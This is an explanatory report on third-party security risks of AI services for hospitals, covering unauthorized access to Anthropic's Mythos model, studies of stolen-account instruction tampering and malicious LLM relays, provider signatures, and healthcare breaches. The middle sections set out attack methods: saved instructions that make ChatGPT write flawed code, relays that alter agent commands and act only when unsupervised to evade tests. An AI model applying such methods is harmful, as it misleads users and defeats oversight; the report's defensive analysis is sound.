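Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic did not release it to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

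Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documentation its reporters viewed, which Gizmodo describes as screenshots and a live demonstration from a member of the group. The evidence that somebody outside the approved companies used Mythos is therefore fairly good, but the explanation of how they did it depends much more on the unnamed source's word.

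By that account, one member worked for a contractor of Anthropic and already had some access to its systems. The group guessed where the model was, using common internet search tools and information from the Mercor breach. Tom's Hardware reports that this information was about Anthropic's file systems and how it had named earlier models.

In a narrower statement, Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a third-party vendor's environment, meaning the systems in which an outside company does work for Anthropic. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had not detected any breach outside that environment or any compromise of its own systems. The statement supports Bloomberg on the likely place of the breach but does not confirm the group's method or the link to Mercor. An undated VKTR article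 notes that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had revoked the access. Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg on 23 April, reported that the group could still use the model.

A later report, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), describes a separate incident, not the result of that investigation. In this incident, reported in October, AI agents reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

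### Why a guess could be enough

The "location" was probably a web address or the model name that a program puts in its request. Names of this kind are easy to guess once somebody knows the pattern. Suppose a name combines one of 50 code words with one of 30 dates (both invented figures). There are then

$$50 \times 30 = 1{,}500$$

possible names, and a program that tries one a second will get through them all in 25 minutes. A random 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, so nobody can find one by guessing.

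Guessing a model's name should not give access to someone without permission to use the model. If the reported account is right, the contractor's login passed authentication because it was genuine, but authorisation failed because the vendor environment let the login call a model the contractor had no approval to use. By contrast, the key stolen from METR could not reach unreleased models.

Restricting who may use a dangerous model is a safety measure, but here it was only as strong as the least secure environment from which someone could call the model. Choosing the Glasswing companies carefully did not stop people who got in through a contractor. This matters to hospitals even if they never use Mythos, because experts are concerned that such a model could help attackers exploit hospital systems, according to CBS News.

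The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and not for cyberattacks. Anthropic also found no sign that its own systems were compromised, so the case is not evidence of physical harm or of an attack on anybody else. But Tom's Hardware reports that the group chose simple tasks to avoid attention. If so, the users limited the damage themselves, and a criminal with the same access might have used the model to look for flaws in a hospital's network. Anthropic's finding has little bearing on that danger, because a person can misuse a model without breaking into anything else.

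### What would have shortened each chain

The companies' own accounts suggest several limits that customers could set or require by contract, each of which would have helped at a different stage of a breach.

**Narrow, expiring tokens** would have helped most in the Drift and Vercel breaches. A website chat agent may need to look up a visitor or record a conversation, but it probably doesn't need to export thousands of support cases. A token without permission to read cases would have kept the attacker from getting many of the passwords pasted into them. At Vercel, an administrator could have blocked "Allow All" requests from applications the company had not approved. Hospitals should do the same, because a doctor who tries a free AI note-taker with a work account could give an unknown company access to hospital email.

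Larsen and colleagues recommend shorter sessions in Salesforce, but the refresh token also needs an expiry date, because otherwise a thief who has it can start a new session. Somebody then has to approve the connection again each time the token expires. For a ward assistant, the hospital should schedule this approval while the old token still works, or the assistant may stop in the middle of a shift.

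A customer can also restrict a token to use from the supplier's network addresses. Drift's genuine traffic came from a published set of addresses, and Salesloft told partners to treat successful connections from anywhere else as suspect. Of the 20 addresses that Google lists for the attacker, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A Salesforce account that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's addresses would have blocked requests from all 20. But the attacker had been inside Drift's AWS environment and might have sent the requests from there instead.

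In the Mythos case, the equivalent limit is to set access by person and by model. Each contractor would have a separate login that could call only the models needed for their work and would expire when the assignment ended. A contractor without approval for Mythos would then be refused even after a correct guess. An approved contractor could still pass Mythos's answers to friends, but separate logins would show whose account the requests came from.

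**Logs that the customer can see** are useful only if they cover the systems where the attacker acted. Drift's customers could find the theft in their Salesforce logs, which survived even though the attacker had deleted the export jobs. An alarm for any connected application that suddenly copied thousands of records might have caught the theft during the ten days it lasted. Customers could not see what had happened in Salesloft's GitHub account five months earlier, but a contract could require the supplier to share such logs, or at least alerts from them. With Mythos, Anthropic could presumably see requests reaching its model, but if several workers in the vendor environment used one account, it would also have needed the vendor's logs to tell them apart.

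Early notice would have mattered in the Mercor case because the Lapsus$ claims were public a week before Anthropic announced Mythos. SANS Internet Storm Center cites a report of them from 31 March. If Mercor had quickly given Anthropic a list of the leaked files that concerned it, Anthropic could have changed the model's name or address before the announcement. Mercor may have provided such a list privately. A new name would only have slowed the guessing, but the warning could also have prompted Anthropic to check which contractors could reach the model.

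A contract can also require a supplier to report breaches at its own suppliers. Salesloft now announces new sub-processors, the outside companies that handle customers' data for it, and it named three between February and May 2026. Customers can use such a list to see whose breaches to watch for. The list would probably not include LiteLLM when a supplier runs the free library on its own machines, because the library's developers do not handle the data. A component inventory is better for finding that kind of dependency.

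Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so no contract would have required Context.ai to warn it. Vercel could have found the connection only by checking which outside applications held tokens for its Google accounts, which Google Workspace administrators can do. A hospital that checks regularly can revoke unneeded tokens before a supplier is breached.

First notices are often incomplete, as Drift customers without a Salesforce connection discovered. A hospital that hears of a breach at its AI assistant's vendor would be wise to cancel every token and key the vendor holds, including those the vendor believes are safe. This may stop the assistant, so staff need to have practised the safe fallback beforehand.

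## Changing an assistant's answers through a stolen account or a relay

An attacker can change what an assistant tells a user without breaking into the model provider, either by using the victim's password or by controlling a service that carries messages between the victim and the model.

### Instructions stored in the account

*Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) examines what an attacker could do with a stolen ChatGPT login. ChatGPT users can save "Custom Instructions", such as a preferred tone or programming language, and the service adds them to every prompt. The paper assumes the attacker cannot alter the model or its training data. The attacker saves an instruction that makes ChatGPT write code with a security flaw, then waits for the victim to use that code in a program the attacker can break into.

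In June 2025, anyone who could log in to an account could change these instructions, and logging in usually took only the password and access to the owner's email. ChatGPT sent no alert, even when the change came from a computer on another continent. The instructions did not appear in a normal conversation, so the owner had to open the settings page to discover the change.

The researchers tested 13 classes of flaw, including database queries that an outsider can hijack, weak encryption and passwords written into the code. They took most of their requests from a collection of real chatbot conversations and an earlier study of coding assistants. They sent each request three times with the malicious instruction and three times without it. The CodeQL scanner flagged flawed code, and the researchers checked unclear cases by hand. For ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, they counted an attack as successful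 only if the explanation beside the code did not reveal the flaw.

The researchers obtained flawed code in every class, but they describe the model's behavior without giving success rates. For at least three classes, including unrestricted file uploads, GPT-4o could write flawed code without any malicious instruction, so the attack added little. For several others, a plain instruction was enough. GPT-4o ignored an open instruction to write unsafe database queries but followed one whose flaw was harder to see. It sometimes added a warning, which the researchers suppressed or disguised. These tests date from January 2025, and newer models may be easier or harder to mislead.

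### What 21 programmers noticed

Ryu and colleagues then asked 21 volunteers, mostly graduate students with security training, to write two short Python programs with ChatGPT's help. One program stored website comments in a database and the other encrypted text. Eight people used an account with malicious instructions. The other 13 used a browser with a malicious extension, a small add-on program. The extension left ChatGPT's answer unchanged on the screen but made the copy button deliver different code, written by a model that the researchers controlled.

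Seven of the eight people in one group and ten of the 13 in the other turned in programs with both planted flaws. None of the other four spotted the attack. One had typed the code by hand instead of copying it, and another thought the odd text on the clipboard was left over from the previous participant. The researchers attributed the other two clean results to shortcomings in their own attack.

The researchers first tested an earlier version of the extension on 22 pilot participants, who are not counted in the main figures. Only two submitted code with both flaws, and four noticed something wrong. One of the four compared the copied code with the code on the screen and found that they differed. The researchers improved the extension after this pilot, so the result of ten in 13 applies to the improved version.

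The groups were also very small. With seven failures among eight people, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to nearly 100%. No comparison group used an untampered ChatGPT. More experienced programmers did slightly better, but that difference could be due to chance.

The study did not test whether a scanner would have protected the participants. CodeQL can recognise at least some of the flaws, since it helped the researchers label the code. But Ryu and colleagues point out that scanners either miss flaws or raise many false alarms, and somebody has to understand each alarm to fix the problem. A person who depends on the assistant to write code cannot safely ask it to make the repairs while it is compromised.

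Their most practical countermeasures are ordinary account protections. The provider could require a physical device, such as a phone or security key, to change stored instructions, or send an email alert when they change, and it could show the current instructions on the main screen. These measures would not stop the extension, because it does not alter the account. The provider could also filter the model's output, but it would have to hold back each answer until it had checked the whole text.

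A stolen user account usually affects only its owner's answers, while control of the cloud account behind a ward assistant can affect other users' answers too, but a user account is much easier to get.

### Between two encrypted connections

Like the AI gateway in the hospital example, a relay forwards requests to model providers, but a stranger may be running it. Customers use relays to save money, to reach several providers with one key, or to reach a provider that doesn't serve their country.

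A relay can read the messages it carries despite encryption, because it is at one end of each encrypted connection. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the customer's program sends an encrypted request to the relay. The relay decrypts it to find out which model should answer, then encrypts it again and sends it to the provider over a second connection. The answer returns the same way. An eavesdropper on either connection sees only scrambled data, but the relay has the full text and can change it. The customer's program can confirm that the answer came from the relay it chose, but not that the model wrote it.

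Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, measured how often relays abuse this position. They bought access to 28 relays through online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each relay in an isolated environment, carried out every command that came back, and observed the effects. They counted a relay as injecting malicious code only if it replaced a command or software package with one that an attacker controlled. They also planted cloud keys and a cryptocurrency key in the traffic to see whether anyone used them. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes the method in more detail.

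| What happened | 28 paid relays | 400 free relays |
|---|---|---|
| The relay inserted malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Somebody used a planted AWS key after it passed through | 0 | 17 |
| Somebody took money with a planted cryptocurrency key | 0 | 1 |

The nine relays that inserted code are about 2.1% of the sample. One case among 28 paid relays is too little evidence to compare them with free ones, but it shows that paying does not guarantee honest service.

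Two of the nine relays hid what they were doing. One changed nothing until it had handled 50 requests. The other acted only when the agent was running commands without asking a person and the project used the programming languages Rust or Go. Both could have passed a short test. More of the 428 may have been set to act only under conditions that the researchers' tests didn't meet, so nine is a minimum for this sample. The count is weak evidence about relays in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the sample left out the private services that large companies use.

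A customer may be using relays it has never heard of, because one relay can forward requests to another. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that any relay in such a chain can change a command without the others detecting it. Liu and colleagues showed how easily a new relay can join a chain by setting up weakly protected decoys, which soon began to carry other people's traffic. The decoys recorded 440 coding sessions and 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so an altered command could have taken effect at once.

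### Altered code that passes its tests

Luo and colleagues showed that a relay can insert a security flaw without failing the tests that software usually has to pass before use. Their relay was designed to alter a coding agent's edits while keeping the program working. They tried it with five models on 12 real repair tasks from Django, a toolkit for building websites, for a total of 60 runs.

A hidden security check failed in 69.0% of these runs, compared with 10.5% without tampering. Only 51.7% of the altered runs passed the ordinary tests, which checked whether the programs worked but not whether they were secure. At most about half of the altered runs can therefore have passed those tests and failed the security check, although the paper's introduction gives the impression that every run that failed the check passed the tests. On a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the altered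 solutions that passed the ordinary tests contained the planted weakness.

Customers can filter what comes back from a relay. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocked downloads from unapproved sites and installations of unapproved packages. It stopped every simulated attack in the basic test and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless commands. When the simulated attacker knew about the filter and used an approved site or a file already on the machine, every attack got through. A second tool, which looked for suspicious features in each command, caught 89.0% of plain attacks but only about half of the disguised ones.

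### What a provider's signature would prove

Filters judge whether a command looks dangerous. A digital signature from the model provider would instead let the customer check whether the command is the one the model produced. Luo and colleagues propose signing a short record, $b$, of each exchange:

$$b = \langle s,\ t,\ H(\kappa(q)),\ H(\kappa(c)) \rangle$$

Here $s$ identifies the session, $t$ is the turn in the conversation, $q$ is the user's request and $c$ is the set of commands in the model's response. The function $\kappa$ puts the text into a standard form, because honest relays often change spacing or the order of fields. $H$ computes a short value, like the checksum described earlier, from the result. The customer's software recomputes $b$ from the request it sent and the response it received, and runs the commands only if the two records match and the signature is valid.

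The record has to include the request. Otherwise a malicious relay could send the model a different question and return its genuine, signed answer. The session and turn numbers stop the relay from reusing an old answer.

A relay could remove the signature, so the customer's software must know in advance that this provider signs its responses. It must get that information, and the key for checking signatures, from a source the relay does not control. The relay can still block a message, but the user will notice that the answer is missing. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the method rejected every altered response and no genuine ones, and it added 0.0167% to the response time.

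The proposal has a serious gap for hospitals because it signs the agent's commands but not the ordinary text, so a relay could change a dose in a drug summary without invalidating the signature. Signing the exact text of the whole response would cover the dose, but harmless reformatting would then cause false alarms. *AEX* (2026) proposes a signed link between a request and the complete response, which would suit written advice better. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) suggests running the relay inside protected hardware that can prove which program it is running. The customer's software would send nothing until it had checked that proof.

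Even a signature on the whole response would prove only that the provider produced that text for that request, not that the text is correct. In the stolen-account attack, the signature would be valid because ChatGPT wrote the flawed code itself, following an instruction saved in the account. The malicious extension could replace the code after the customer's software had checked the signature. Signing would also not protect secrets in the request, since the relay may already have copied them.

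Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed the commands its models send to agents. *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key*, a blog post by the AI software vendor Airia, reports that Anthropic signs its models' extended reasoning but not their text or commands.

### From code to a drug summary

All these experiments measured code or the use of tools. It is an inference that the same methods would change clinical or industrial advice.

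The inference is strong for relays, because a relay can replace one number with another whatever the number means, and the model cannot prevent the change. The inference is weaker for stored instructions, because a model might refuse to give a false dose or might add a warning, as GPT-4o sometimes did with unsafe code. Ryu and colleagues did not test medical questions.

A hospital is also unlikely to buy model access from an anonymous online shop. The risk is greater if an intruder takes over the gateway of the hospital's software vendor, or if a doctor asks a question through a personal ChatGPT account. A relay's operator doesn't have to intend harm. *VeriRouter* (2026) considers relays that insert sponsored content or favour models from an affiliated company, and a relay could promote a sponsor's drug in the same way.

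Altered advice could do harm faster than altered code. Flawed code usually causes harm only after it is in use and an attacker has exploited it, which gives reviewers time to find the flaw. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) is concerned with relays because a changed response can alter a project's files as well as the text a developer reads. On a hospital ward, changing the text may be enough to cause harm, because a nurse may act on a wrong dose at the next medicine round and the only check may be someone reading in a hurry. At a water plant, an altered maintenance instruction might omit the step of switching off the power.

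The nearest equivalent to a software test is a prescribing system that compares each dose with fixed limits. It would catch a tenfold overdose. But if the relay deleted a warning to halve the dose for patients with poor kidney function, the system might accept the full dose because it is normal for most people, just as the ordinary tests accepted insecure code that worked.

### Checking twenty answers a day

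A hospital could ask a pharmacist to check a random sample of the assistant's answers each day. Suppose an attacker alters 1 answer in 200 and the pharmacist checks 20 (both invented figures). If $p$ is the proportion of altered answers and $n$ is the number checked, the chance that one answer is unaltered is $1-p$, and the chance that all the checked answers are unaltered is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing at least one altered answer is therefore

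$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.995^{20} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 9.5% a day. On average, the pharmacist would see the first one after ten or eleven days. If the assistant gives 1,000 answers a day, doctors would have received about 50 altered answers by then. To have a 95% chance of seeing one on any given day, the pharmacist would have to check about 600 answers. The calculation also assumes that the pharmacist recognises every altered answer. If half of them look correct, the daily chance falls to about 4.9%.

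A targeted attack is even harder to find. Suppose the attacker alters only 1 in 5,000 of all answers, all of them about one dangerous drug. The same daily sample then has a 0.4% chance of including an altered answer, and the first one would take an average of 250 days to appear in a sample. The harm may not shrink in proportion, because the attacker can choose the patients for whom a wrong answer is most dangerous.

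The hospital can improve its chances by checking more answers about high-risk drugs. If the targeted drug accounts for 1 answer in 100, then 1 in 50 of the answers about it is altered. Checking 20 of those answers a day gives a 33% chance of finding an altered one that day, although the hospital has to guess the right drug.

The pharmacist should check real answers and not just send test questions, because a relay that can detect an agent running without supervision might also detect a test. The best copy to check is the text that reached the patient's record. The provider's log contains the answer from before the relay changed it, and with a malicious extension, the doctor's screen can show the genuine answer while the copied text is false.

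Software could check every answer by comparing that text with the provider's log, which would reveal changes made in transit. It would not reveal a malicious stored instruction, because both copies of the answer would contain the same bad advice. To find such an instruction, the hospital needs to compare the assistant's current instructions with an approved copy, which is quick no matter how many answers the assistant gives.

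## Hospitals and the breach at Xsolis

In January 2026, somebody stole files about nearly 1.4 million patients from Xsolis, an American company that sells AI software for utilisation management. Utilisation management means judging whether a patient needs a treatment or a hospital stay and whether insurance covers it. Help Net Security's *Phishing attack on healthcare firm Xsolis impacts 1.4 million people* (2026) reports that Xsolis has more than 600 hospitals and health insurers as customers. Patients rarely deal with Xsolis, because the hospital chooses the supplier and sends it their records.

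### What the thief took

The intruder got in by phishing, which means tricking somebody into giving away a password or running harmful software. According to Xsolis (2026), the attack happened on 20 January and the company discovered it on 22 January, when it ended the intruder's access and isolated the affected machines and user accounts. Its investigation found that the intruder had taken "a limited number of files". Xsolis has not explained how the phishing worked or what the deceived person's account had access to. It told patients by letter that it had since reset passwords for all users and key accounts and tightened its handling of credentials. These steps suggest that the intruder used a stolen login, though many companies take them after any break-in.

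The US Department of Health and Human Services lists 1,396,519 people affected by the breach (Ticong, 2026, *Healthcare Vendor Xsolis Reports Breach Affecting 1.4M People*). The data varied from patient to patient. Legacy Health's *Notice of Xsolis Phishing Attack* (2026) lists dates of birth, insurance details, treatment dates and diagnoses, among other things. Nobody can cancel an exposed diagnosis the way a hospital can cancel a supplier's access token. Infirmary Health (2026), an Alabama hospital group with about 89,770 affected patients, also lists Social Security numbers.

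Xsolis has not published a list of the customers involved. The HIPAA Journal's *Xsolis Data Breach Affects 1.4M Individuals* names nine health systems, including Mayo Clinic and UW Medicine, and Infirmary Health is a tenth. TechTarget's *Healthcare AI platform Xsolis suffers data breach impacting 1.4M individuals* reports that about 23,600 UW Medicine patients were affected. UW Medicine and Infirmary Health together account for only about 8% of the people affected.

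The letter to patients is vaguer than the public notice. It says their information "may have been accessed", although Xsolis had already announced that the intruder took files. Both documents say there is no evidence of misuse. That is only mildly reassuring, because a thief can keep stolen records for years, and a patient who suffers identity fraud may be unable to trace it to Xsolis.

### Ninety-one days

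Mayo Clinic learned of the breach on 23 April, 91 days after Xsolis discovered it. The public notice followed on 5 June. Identifying whose records are in stolen files takes time, but a supplier can tell its customers about a break-in before finishing that work.

The delay would matter far more if an intruder had changed the software's recommendations. A hospital that found out in April might then have relied on false recommendations for three months. Notice in January would have let it stop relying on the software and review the decisions the software had supported since the attack. A contract should therefore require immediate notice of any intrusion that could have reached the software or its settings, even if the supplier doesn't yet know which patients' data the intruder saw.

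Rochester Regional Health, in New York, was no longer using Xsolis when its patients got their letters. Security Magazine's *Error in Breach Notice Leaves Victims Confused, Skeptical* (2026) calls the company "a previously used partner." If the relationship had ended by January, Xsolis kept the patients' data after its work was finished. It may have had a legal reason to keep some records, but the hospital was still exposed to a break-in at a former supplier. Before a contract ends, a hospital should agree with the supplier on what will be deleted and when, and ask for proof of deletion, including from backups.

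Many patients took the letters for a scam and threw them away, because the letters came from Xsolis and called the hospital group by the wrong name, "Rochester Regional Medical Center". The discarded letters contained the code that patients needed to enrol in free identity monitoring.

### Stolen records and unchanged advice

The notices from Xsolis and its customers describe stolen data. None reports an altered recommendation, a patient wrongly refused care or an interruption of the software. The public record therefore shows a loss of confidentiality, but not of integrity or availability. The lack of such reports is only weak evidence that the recommendations stayed correct, because the notices do not mention any check of them.

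The intruder had access for two days at most, according to Xsolis, and may not have had permission to change the software. Hypothetically, altered software might list patients with a certain condition as no longer needing a hospital bed. A doctor who knows the patient could overrule it, and an insurer's refusal can usually be appealed, but a patient sent home too early may get worse before anyone reviews the decision.

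A supplier can also harm patients when its services go down. In a survey of 200 healthcare executives and IT leaders cited by TechTarget, about 85% reported at least one disruption caused by an outside supplier in the past year. Omega Systems, which ran the survey, sells IT and security services, and "disruption" can cover anything from a slow website to a closed laboratory. Studies of hospitals and laboratories hit by ransomware give better evidence of the effects on patients.

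### Synnovis: when blood tests stopped

On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that tests blood, urine and tissue samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. They used ransomware, software that locks a victim's systems until the victim pays. According to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025), the loss of testing capacity delayed more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and planned procedures. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that the attackers also stole patient data.

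Two large hospital trusts, Guy's and St Thomas' and King's College Hospital, co-own Synnovis with a private laboratory company, but this did not protect them from losing its services. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* also lists Lewisham and Greenwich hospitals, mental health and community services, and family doctors in six boroughs among those affected. Other laboratories took over some of the testing. NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* thanks them for about three months of help. By then, the hospitals' own testing services had returned, but a backlog remained.

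One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the disruption. The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS* reports that in 2025, after a detailed review, the trust found several factors that had contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. This is much stronger evidence than a newspaper's guess, because the trust examined the patient's care. But the finding does not mean that the patient would have lived if the result had come on time, and the trust did not say how much the delay mattered compared with the other factors.

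The case meets all three conditions for physical harm set out at the beginning. A result was missing, a patient went without it, and the fallback did not supply it in time. HSJ, the British health-service magazine that first reported the finding, describes a wider review of harm across the hospitals, family doctors and mental health trusts. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of 170 incidents of patient harm from the Synnovis attack, as well as the one death.

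### Measuring deaths across many attacks

A review of one death cannot show how often ransomware kills. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) estimates ransomware's effect across many hospitals, using records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. An earlier version of the paper (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) says the data cover 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021 that affected 163 hospitals.

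They could not simply compare patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had already left. People with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day, and they also tend to be sicker. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at hospitals that nobody had attacked, in the same state but a different hospital region, and subtracted the result:

$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{in}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{in}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

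Here $A$ is the death rate at attacked hospitals and $C$ the rate at comparison hospitals. "In" means patients still in hospital on the day the attack began, and "before" means those admitted in the previous five weeks whose stays had already ended. The subtraction makes a large difference because, even where there was no attack, patients still in hospital had a death rate about 2.8 percentage points higher before the researchers adjusted for how ill patients were.

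The attack raised the death rate by 1.27 percentage points, against a sample average of 3.74%. That is a relative increase of 34%, or about 13 extra deaths per 1,000 patients caught in an attack. The standard error in Neprash and colleagues' appendix is 0.44 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 21 extra deaths per 1,000. Against a second comparison group of hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, the increase was 1.40 points, or 38%.

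Several details make it likely that the attacks caused these deaths. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and treatment. Nothing they measured about a hospital consistently predicted when an attack would come, and the earlier version reports larger effects in more severe attacks. The patients were also already in hospital, so a change in who arrived during the attack cannot explain the result. (New arrivals did change: Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) quotes the published abstract's figure of a 17–24% fall in hospital volume in the first week.)

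Two very large attacks account for much of the precision. Without them, the first estimate falls only slightly, to 1.15 points, but its 95% interval just includes zero. The estimate from the second comparison group remains clearly positive. The study also covers only Medicare patients and deaths in hospital, and it averages severe shutdowns with attacks that caused little disruption. According to Straw and colleagues, the study's estimate of the total is 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients, or about one a month.

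Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients already in hospitals near one under attack. But in a study that Straw and colleagues review, the share of people with cardiac arrests outside hospital who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at neighbouring hospitals. Both findings can be right, because a crowded emergency department affects a cardiac patient in an ambulance much more than a patient already in a ward bed. The size of the fall is uncertain, however, because the study covers the area around a single attack and cardiac arrests are uncommon.

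*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, which was not primarily about WannaCry, found that English hospitals affected by the ransomware in 2017 had a death index about 7.3 points higher that year (95% interval 3.4 to 11.1). This is weaker evidence that the attack caused deaths than it appears, because the disruption lasted days and the index covered the whole year. Hospitals that were already struggling may also have been more likely to have outdated computers, which would explain at least part of the difference.

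### What carries over to an AI supplier

None of these was an attack on an AI system. It would be wrong to apply the 34% increase to the loss of one AI assistant, because ransomware can cut off access to patient records, scans, laboratory results and telephones all at once, whereas a hospital that loses only the assistant still has those systems.

Losing an AI service can harm patients in the same way as losing a laboratory service, because the harm doesn't depend on how the service works inside. A doctor who cannot get an urgent result faces the same problem whether the result comes from a laboratory machine or a model. The attacks also show that a fallback may have to last for months, as it did for three months in London. Staff who can manage without a system for an afternoon may not manage for that long.

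These studies provide much less evidence about false answers. Staff who don't know that an assistant's advice has changed keep working as usual, so the harm could be smaller each day but last much longer.

### Four tools on the same ward

How soon staff notice a fault in a tool, and whether they can work without it, depends on what the tool is used for. The table compares four common uses. Its entries are inferences from how the tools work, not from recorded failures of AI products.

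| Tool | If it stops | If its output is wrong | Working without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Bills pile up over days | An insurer or patient objects, often weeks later | Staff catch up later |
| Note-taking | The doctor notices at the next appointment | An omission may surface only when someone relies on the note | The doctor types the note |
| Image triage | Staff may notice only when urgent scans wait too long | A radiologist finds the error on reaching the scan | Staff read scans in order of arrival or sort them by hand |
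| Dosing | Staff notice at the next dose | The first sign may be the patient's reaction | Trained staff calculate and check by hand |

Xsolis's product is most like the billing tool, since people can review a hospital stay by hand and an hour's delay seldom matters. But it is riskier than a program that only prints invoices, because its recommendations concern patients' care.

A note-taking tool can cause harm when somebody uses its notes to make a decision. One study that Straw and colleagues review found that if staff missed an allergy at admission during a cyberattack, they were unlikely to discover it later on the ward. A tool that leaves an allergy out of the note could do the same damage without any outage. The doctor is the best check, but only if she reads the note while she still remembers the conversation.

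An image-triage tool moves the most urgent scans to the front of the queue. Suppose 30 scans are waiting and a radiologist needs four minutes for each (both invented figures). A scan that shows bleeding in the brain, if it arrives last and the tool fails to flag it, waits

$$30 \times 4 = 120 \text{ minutes.}$$

The radiologist will probably recognise the bleeding on first seeing the scan, but that will be two hours too late. A human check protects this patient only if it happens in time. A ward could reduce the danger by letting the doctor who ordered the scan mark it as urgent, whatever priority the tool assigns.

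Staff have the least time to respond when a dosing tool fails. Straw and colleagues cite a paper on intensive care units, where computers often calculate doses and read trends, and where losing those computers raises the risk of medication errors. Their review also describes clinicians who had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory when a cloud service failed. A printed record of each patient's current doses would have been a better fallback. Staff also need to practise the calculations, or they may have lost the skill by the time the tool fails. Some dosing and triage tools count as medical devices and have their own security requirements.

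### Ten hospitals and one supplier

A hospital that prepares for the loss of its own supplier may assume that its neighbours can help. Suppose ten hospitals each face a 2% chance every year of losing the supplier of a clinical tool. The expected number of hospitals that lose it is

$$10 \times 0.02 = 0.2$$

a year, or one hospital every five years on average. This is true whether each has its own supplier or all ten share one. The difference is in how the losses fall. With ten independent suppliers, the chance that at least one hospital loses its tool in a given year is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, but usually the other nine can help. With a shared supplier, nothing happens in 98% of years, and in the other 2% all ten hospitals lose the tool together.

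| Chance in one year | Ten independent suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hospital loses the tool | 18.3% | 2% |
| Three or more lose it | 0.09% | 2% |
| All ten lose it | About 1 in $10^{17}$ | 2% |

If the region has enough spare staff and equipment to cover two hospitals, the middle row matters most. Losses exceed that capacity about once in 1,160 years with independent suppliers and once in 50 years with a shared one. The expected number of losses is 0.2 in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference. In south-east London, hospitals and family doctors lost the same laboratories on the same day and needed help from outside the group.

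The 2% is an invented figure. For comparison, *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* counts 163 of 4,531 American hospitals attacked over six years, or about 0.6% a year. Those attacks hit hospitals directly, and suppliers may face a different risk. A large supplier can afford better security than ten small ones, but it is a more valuable target. If sharing one supplier halved the risk to 1%, the expected number of losses would fall to 0.1 a year. All ten hospitals would still fail together once a century on average, far more often than three or more would fail together with independent suppliers.

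When hospitals share a supplier, a single breach can also expose data from many of them, as the Xsolis breach did for at least ten health systems. Different suppliers may not be independent, because a failure in a cloud service or gateway library they all use can stop all of them. Hospitals that plan to help each other should therefore compare what their suppliers depend on, and keep at least one way of working that does not rely on any of those dependencies.

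## Robot fleets controlled through one cloud service

A robot maker's cloud service exposes many customers to a single breach, as a supplier shared by many hospitals does, and it can also control their machines' movements. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, who works on AI for a property management company, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. According to DroneXL (2026), he used Claude Code to work out how DJI's app communicates with the company's servers, then built his own program to communicate with them the same way. When he connected it with the token for his own vacuum, thousands of vacuums belonging to other people also responded.

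### How one token reached thousands of homes

A robot and its owner's phone usually communicate through a message broker, a server that receives messages and passes them on. DJI's broker used MQTT, a common standard for household devices. MQTT sorts messages into channels called topics, and a device subscribes to a topic to receive what others send there (Business Standard, 2026). For example, vacuum 123 might report its battery level on the topic "vacuum/123/status" and receive commands on "vacuum/123/commands" (both invented names). The owner's app would subscribe to the first topic and send messages to the second.

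MQTT also has wildcards, symbols that stand for any name. A subscription to "vacuum/+/status" covers the status of every vacuum. The maker's monitoring software may need that, but the broker should refuse it to a customer. DJI's broker authenticated clients by checking that their tokens were valid, but it had no authorisation for individual topics, so anyone with a valid token could subscribe to any topic.

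If $N$ owners have one vacuum each, the broker should accept $N$ combinations of token and vacuum. Without the second check, it accepts $N^2$, which is almost 45 million for 6,700 vacuums. An attacker then needs only one token to reach every vacuum. Encryption doesn't help, because the broker delivers the readable message to every subscriber.

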